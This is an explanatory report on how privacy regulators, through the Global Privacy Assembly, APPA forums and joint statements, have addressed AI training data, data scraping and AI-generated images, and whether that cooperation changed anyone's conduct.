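Members adopted the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025) in Seoul on 19 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Global Privacy Assembly adopted Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure*. Falk's term had ended thirteen months earlier. The OAIC is the resolution's only sponsor, with fifteen co-sponsors, including the regulators of Canada, France, Ireland, Italy and New Zealand. The US Federal Trade Commission abstained. The OAIC submitted the resolution in its own name, and it does not appear in the AI working group's work plan, although the OAIC was still a member of the group.

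The resolution has eight principles. They apply to a model's initial training and to fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model with a smaller dataset.

| Point | 2023 resolution | 2025 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Generative AI, from design to use | AI models generally, with a focus on training |
| Data already public | Needs a legal basis | Needs a legal basis, assessed in light of people's reasonable expectations of privacy |
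| Impact assessment | Must come before training on personal data | An example of how to show compliance in high-risk projects |
| False training data | Businesses must review and filter it | Developers must take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy |
| Extraction of training data | Security measures should aim to prevent it | Safeguards should prevent and detect attempts |
| Legal and safe before launch | Developers must establish both | No equivalent |
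| Outside audits | Businesses should allow them | No equivalent |

The accuracy principle repeats two sentences from the OAIC's 2024 guidance almost word for word, including the phrase "commensurate with the likely increased level of risk in an AI context". This overlap is stronger evidence that the OAIC shaped the text than a place on the sponsor list, though it points to the office under Falk's successors rather than to Falk herself.

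The main additions concern the choice of data. A developer should consider whether it could train the model without personal data, or reduce the amount by technical means such as anonymisation. The Sydney firm would have to consider this for its forum pages before deciding how to filter them. To reuse data it already held, the firm would need a new purpose compatible with the original one, consent, or legal authority.

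Members also worried that personal data could pass from model to model without a legal basis through distillation, in which a developer uses one model's output to train another. If a second firm trained its chatbot on the Sydney firm's answers, it might acquire details about the woman with diabetes without copying the forum. But distillation appears only in the introductory part of the resolution, and none of the eight principles deals with it specifically.

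Under the 2025 text, people should be able to request deletion of their data and object to its use, but the text still doesn't explain what a developer must do to a model already trained on that data.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025) presents the new resolution as part of a move from broad statements about AI to specific problems. That fairly describes its scope, but the resolution is less demanding than the 2023 text on impact assessments, false data and audits. Members expressly referred to the 2023 resolution and did not withdraw it, so a checker should apply both and use the stricter demand where they differ.

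At the same meeting, the Global Privacy Assembly adopted its *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025), which Canada's regulator submitted on behalf of the AI working group. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the person overseeing a system needs the power to act independently, a clear role, suitable expertise and enough resources. A letting agent who had two minutes per application and always accepted the chatbot's summary would not meet that standard.

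### The 2026 meeting

The Assembly went further on AI in schools when it met in Brussels in November 2026, a meeting reported in Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026). *AI and Education*, from the French regulator CNIL, summarises the eleven principles of the resolution adopted there. The child's best interests come first, and separate principles cover automated decisions and contracts with suppliers. If the Sydney firm sold its chatbot to a school, a checker would need to consider these principles as well as the 2023 and 2025 texts. Members also undertook to stress the need for a legal framework for AI in education, whereas in 2023 they had emphasised that existing law already applied to generative AI.

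Members also adopted a resolution on agentic AI, meaning systems that can carry out a series of actions with limited supervision. The CNIL mentions it without describing its terms. The subject follows naturally from the 2023 resolution, which deals mostly with what a system learns and produces. A chatbot that could also email applicants or book viewings for the agency would raise further questions about who had authorised each use of the applicants' data.

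## Asia Pacific meetings and joint statements on AI

Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities (APPA) is a smaller, regional counterpart to the Global Privacy Assembly. The OAIC and other regulators formed it in 1992. Its members include national regulators, such as Japan's and Singapore's, and state or provincial ones, such as Queensland's and British Columbia's. Malaysia became the 21st member in June 2024, and Thailand joined in 2025. APPA holds one forum online and one in person each year, according to *New Zealand hosts Asia Pacific privacy regulators*, from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner New Zealand.

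### How an APPA forum works

*The 60th APPA Forum* (2023), by OIC Queensland, the state's privacy regulator, sets out the agenda of the Sydney meeting. Members approved the minutes of the last forum and heard from APPA's working groups. Each authority then reported on the past six months in its own jurisdiction, and these reports were the basis for a moderated discussion. Members discussed governance in a session of their own. On the second day, they heard from other networks, including the Assembly and its enforcement working group, and approved a communiqué they had discussed in draft the day before.

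Later forums followed much the same order and restricted who could attend some sessions. At Macao in 2025, the first session was for members only, and the next also admitted observers from other regulators. Academics and companies could join the last session of the day, and the guest list included a legal director from the Chinese technology company Huawei. The meeting's communiqué (APPA, 2025) records topics and speakers but doesn't commit members to any policy.

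A forum gives regulators information, contacts and sometimes a common message. It can't issue binding rules or joint fines, because each authority enforces only its own law. Two members can still investigate together if their laws allow it. For example, Global Trade Alert reports that the OAIC and New Zealand's regulator were both investigating a data breach at Latitude, a consumer lender, but doesn't link their cooperation to APPA.

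APPA's technology working group launched its *Guide to Getting Started with Anonymisation* (2025) at the online forum on 11 June 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore guide to getting started on anonymisation*. APPA's guide has five steps: know the data, remove direct identifiers such as names, alter indirect ones such as birth dates, measure the remaining risk, and manage it.

For the fourth step, the guide recommends using k-anonymity for simple datasets. Its example is a table of nine people with their age range, partial postcode and favourite television show. The smallest group with the same age range and partial postcode has two people, so k is 2. Someone who knew the age and postcode of a person in that group would have at best an even chance of picking out their record. Singapore's regulator recommends a k of at least 5, along with other safeguards.

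The Assembly's 2025 resolution suggests anonymisation as one technique for AI training data. But the guide is an introduction to anonymising simple datasets, so it would be of limited use to a developer with millions of web pages. It also carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily reflect members' official policy and doesn't replace guidance from national regulators.

### AI at the forums

AI was on the agenda at the 58th forum, which 17 members attended in Singapore in late 2022, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Data protection authorities from Asia Pacific region discuss privacy issues, best practices* (2022). At the 59th forum, in Mexico in June 2023, regulators wanted more cross-border cooperation on AI and warned businesses and public bodies that existing privacy law applied to it. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner New Zealand's *Privacy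 regulators seek to work together to address AI issues*, Commissioner Michael Webster argued that enforcing existing law together would give policymakers time to decide what new rules they needed. Falk took a similar position in her speech that October.

The OAIC updated members at the Mexico forum on the Australian government's review of the Privacy Act. The review had proposed the "fair and reasonable" rule that Falk discussed in the same speech.

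The OAIC hosted the 60th forum in Sydney on 30 November and 1 December 2023, about three weeks after Falk announced that she would not seek another term. She opened the meeting and introduced the second day. OIC Queensland reports that eighteen members attended, but its list names Victoria's regulator twice.

AI and biometrics were among the forum's themes but came up mainly in members' reports on their own jurisdictions. The three main presentations were about New Zealand's privacy guidance, cross-border data flows and children's privacy. Sarah Ghali, an OAIC assistant commissioner, moderated a panel on how privacy regulators work with regulators in other fields. At dinner, the head of Australia's competition regulator spoke about a group through which several Australian regulators cooperate on digital platforms. Falk had recommended this kind of connection to lawyers a year earlier.

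After the forum's closing remarks, attendees could go to a separate event, "Cracking the AI Code". The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank with corporate members, ran it for regulators and people from industry, universities, civil society and government. Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, spoke there on a panel about generative AI, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner Dufresne joins Asia Pacific counterparts to discuss progress* (2023). APPA's members had already approved their communiqué, so the discussion at this event isn't evidence of what they agreed.

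The 61st forum, held online in June 2024, was the last before Falk's term ended, and members thanked her for her contribution. OIC Queensland's *The 61st APPA Forum* (2024) describes more sessions on AI than there were in Sydney. Hong Kong's regulator presented a model framework for protecting personal data in AI, a US employment commissioner gave a recorded talk on AI at work, and a panel discussed synthetic data, which consists of artificial records that imitate real ones.

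Members of the Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities (APPA) continued to discuss AI after Falk left. Seventeen members met in Tokyo in November 2024, with AI governance among the themes, according to OIC Queensland's *OIC presents at the 62nd APPA Forum* (2024). The June 2025 forum covered AI and the use of biometrics against retail crime, the issue in the Bunnings case. Fifteen members, including the OAIC, met in Macao in November 2025 and discussed the role of privacy regulators in an era of AI.

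Hong Kong hosted the 65th forum on 16–17 June 2026, and more than 100 representatives attended. *Privacy Commissioner’s Office Hosts the 65th Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities Forum* (PCPD, 2026) describes a roundtable on agentic AI that PCPD, the city's privacy regulator, ran with Singapore's regulator. Regulators had stressed in Mexico that existing privacy law applied to AI, and in Hong Kong they asked whether it was sufficient. PCPD describes the exchange as candid but reports no agreed answer.

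### Joint statements

Privacy authorities can issue a joint statement without waiting for the Assembly's annual meeting or a vote of all its members, because only the authorities that sign it need to agree. Members of the Assembly's enforcement working group issued two statements on data scraping, the automated copying of data from websites. The group later coordinated another on AI-generated images. Five regulators began a fourth, on data governance for AI, at a summit in Paris.

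| Statement | Signatories | Who signed for the OAIC | Main request or commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scraping, August 2023 | 12 | Deputy Commissioner Elizabeth Hampton, while Falk led the office | Websites should protect public personal data from unlawful scraping |
| Data scraping, October 2024 | 16 | Carly Kind | Websites should also supervise the scraping they allow and follow privacy law when training AI |
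| AI data governance, February 2025 | 5, later 19 or 20 | Carly Kind | Regulators will clarify how privacy law applies to AI and share what they learn |
| AI-generated images, February 2026 | 61 | Nobody | Organisations should prevent harmful images of real people and remove them quickly |

### Data scraping

Regulators including those of Britain, Canada, Hong Kong and Mexico signed the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2023). They worried that criminals could use scraped data for fraud and that companies could use it to fill facial recognition databases, as Clearview had done. They sent the statement to the owners of YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, LinkedIn, Weibo and X, and invited these companies to show within a month how they met the statement's expectations.

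The signatories wanted websites to combine several defences. A site could limit how many profiles one account can view per hour, watch for new accounts that search for other users unusually fast, and block the IP addresses of suspected bots. It could also take legal action against scrapers and make them delete what they had copied. The statement created no legal duties beyond those in each country's law, as Bird & Bird's *Data scraping to harvest personal information is on the rise* explains.

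Several of the companies replied in writing or met the regulators online. An industry group that works against unauthorised scraping and a commercial scraping company also came forward. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2024) summarises the talks. The social media companies generally said they already used many of the suggested defences. They also used others, such as random account addresses that are harder for software to guess. They reported that scrapers were using AI to imitate real users, and that the companies themselves were using AI to detect scrapers.

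Some companies also admitted that they let others collect data in bulk under contract and could find it hard to tell how those parties then used it. The regulators responded that a contract requiring a customer to obey the law is not enough. They said a website should limit what data the customer may take and for what purpose, check that the customer complies, and act if it doesn't. This advice was more specific than anything in the first statement, which had dealt mainly with keeping out unwanted scrapers.

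In the concluding statement, the signatories also called on companies that train AI on scraped data or on their own users' posts to follow principles like those in the Assembly's 2023 generative AI resolution. The OAIC had not co-sponsored that resolution, but it endorsed similar principles when Kind signed the statement.

The number of signatories in 2024 is slightly unclear. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Global privacy authorities issue follow-up joint statement on data scraping* (2024) refers to Dufresne and counterparts from 16 other authorities, which would make 17, but the statement itself lists 16, including Canada.

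### Data governance for AI

Kind signed the next statement with the regulators of France, Ireland, Korea and the UK while visiting the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. According to CNIL's *Data governance and AI* (2025), the French and Korean regulators organised the event with the OECD.

In the OAIC's *Joint statement on building trustworthy data governance frameworks*, the regulators committed to developing a shared understanding of when AI training is lawful, exchanging information on safety measures, and monitoring AI's technical and social effects. They also promised to reduce legal uncertainty, perhaps through regulatory sandboxes (in which companies test products under supervision), and to work more closely with competition, consumer and intellectual property authorities. None of these commitments has a deadline or a measure of success. The statement contains no requests to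 named companies, so there is no company response to assess.

More regulators signed the Paris joint statement on 17 September 2025, during the Assembly's meeting in Seoul. CNIL's *Joint Statement on Trustworthy Data Governance for AI* (2025) gives the total as twenty. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner New Zealand's *Joint statement on trustworthy data governance for AI* gives nineteen, leaving out the Netherlands. On 19 September, the Assembly adopted the OAIC's resolution on training data, which deals with the first of the Paris commitments. But the OAIC had published guidance on the same subject four months before the Paris statement, so the statement may have had little influence on the resolution.

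### AI-generated images of real people

The 61 signatories of the EDPS's *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026) were concerned about tools that create realistic pictures of people, especially intimate ones, without their consent. They asked organisations to build in safeguards against misuse, explain what their systems can do, give people an easy way to have harmful images removed, and give children extra protection. They named no company and set no date for replies.

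The only Australian signatory was OIC Queensland, the state's regulator, which announced its support in *Data protection authorities issue joint statement on AI-generated imagery and privacy concerns* (2026). The OAIC doesn't appear to have explained why it didn't sign. One reason may be that Australia has a separate online safety regulator, eSafety, which can order the removal of some harmful material, although Britain has one too and its privacy regulator signed.

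The statement followed an international scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, after users edited images of real women and children to show them in revealing clothing. Rintoul reports in *Australia's internet regulator launches second probe into X* that Indonesia and Malaysia moved to suspend Grok, and that eSafety, the UK and California opened investigations. X then announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in this way. The privacy regulators' statement came later, so it did not prompt these measures.

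Regulators discussed deepfakes again at the Assembly's November 2026 meeting, according to Guernsey Press. They also discussed smart glasses, which are similar to the sunglasses Falk had asked lawyers to imagine four years earlier.

### Whether cooperation changed anyone's conduct

The scraping statements are the best test, because the regulators approached particular companies and waited for answers. The result is encouraging but weak. The companies took part voluntarily and described their own defences, many of which they said they already had. The concluding statement doesn't link any new measure to a named company. In 2023 the regulators asked websites to collect figures on scraping incidents, but the 2024 text contains none, so it is impossible to tell whether scraping fell.

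The signatories saw an advantage in having avoided "formal, resource-intensive enforcement action". This saves small regulators resources, and companies have some reason to speak more openly when they don't face a penalty. It also means nobody used investigative powers to test the companies' answers.

None of the four statements announced an investigation. DLA Piper's *What is data scraping?* (2025) notes that the OAIC had made a number of determinations about scraping by August 2025, but the OAIC was already pursuing scrapers before the first statement. Its joint investigation of Clearview, for example, began three years before that statement.

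An effect on the regulators' own advice is easier to trace. They based their 2024 expectations about contracts, and their advice that small businesses could use cheaper tools such as bot detection, directly on what the companies had told them. The link to the OAIC's generative AI guidance is weaker. The OAIC said only that the two publications coincided, in its *Global privacy authorities issue follow-up joint statement on data scraping*.

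APPA's influence is even harder to isolate. At least five of the twelve authorities that signed the first scraping statement, including the OAIC, also attended the Sydney forum. But they issued the statement as members of the Assembly's working group, two months after APPA's call for cooperation in Mexico, and may have started preparing it before that call. Some APPA members have since made firmer arrangements with each other. Hong Kong's regulator signed agreements with its Korean and Singaporean counterparts to work together on privacy and AI, according to Human Resources Online's *Hong Kong's PCPD launches data and privacy academy*.
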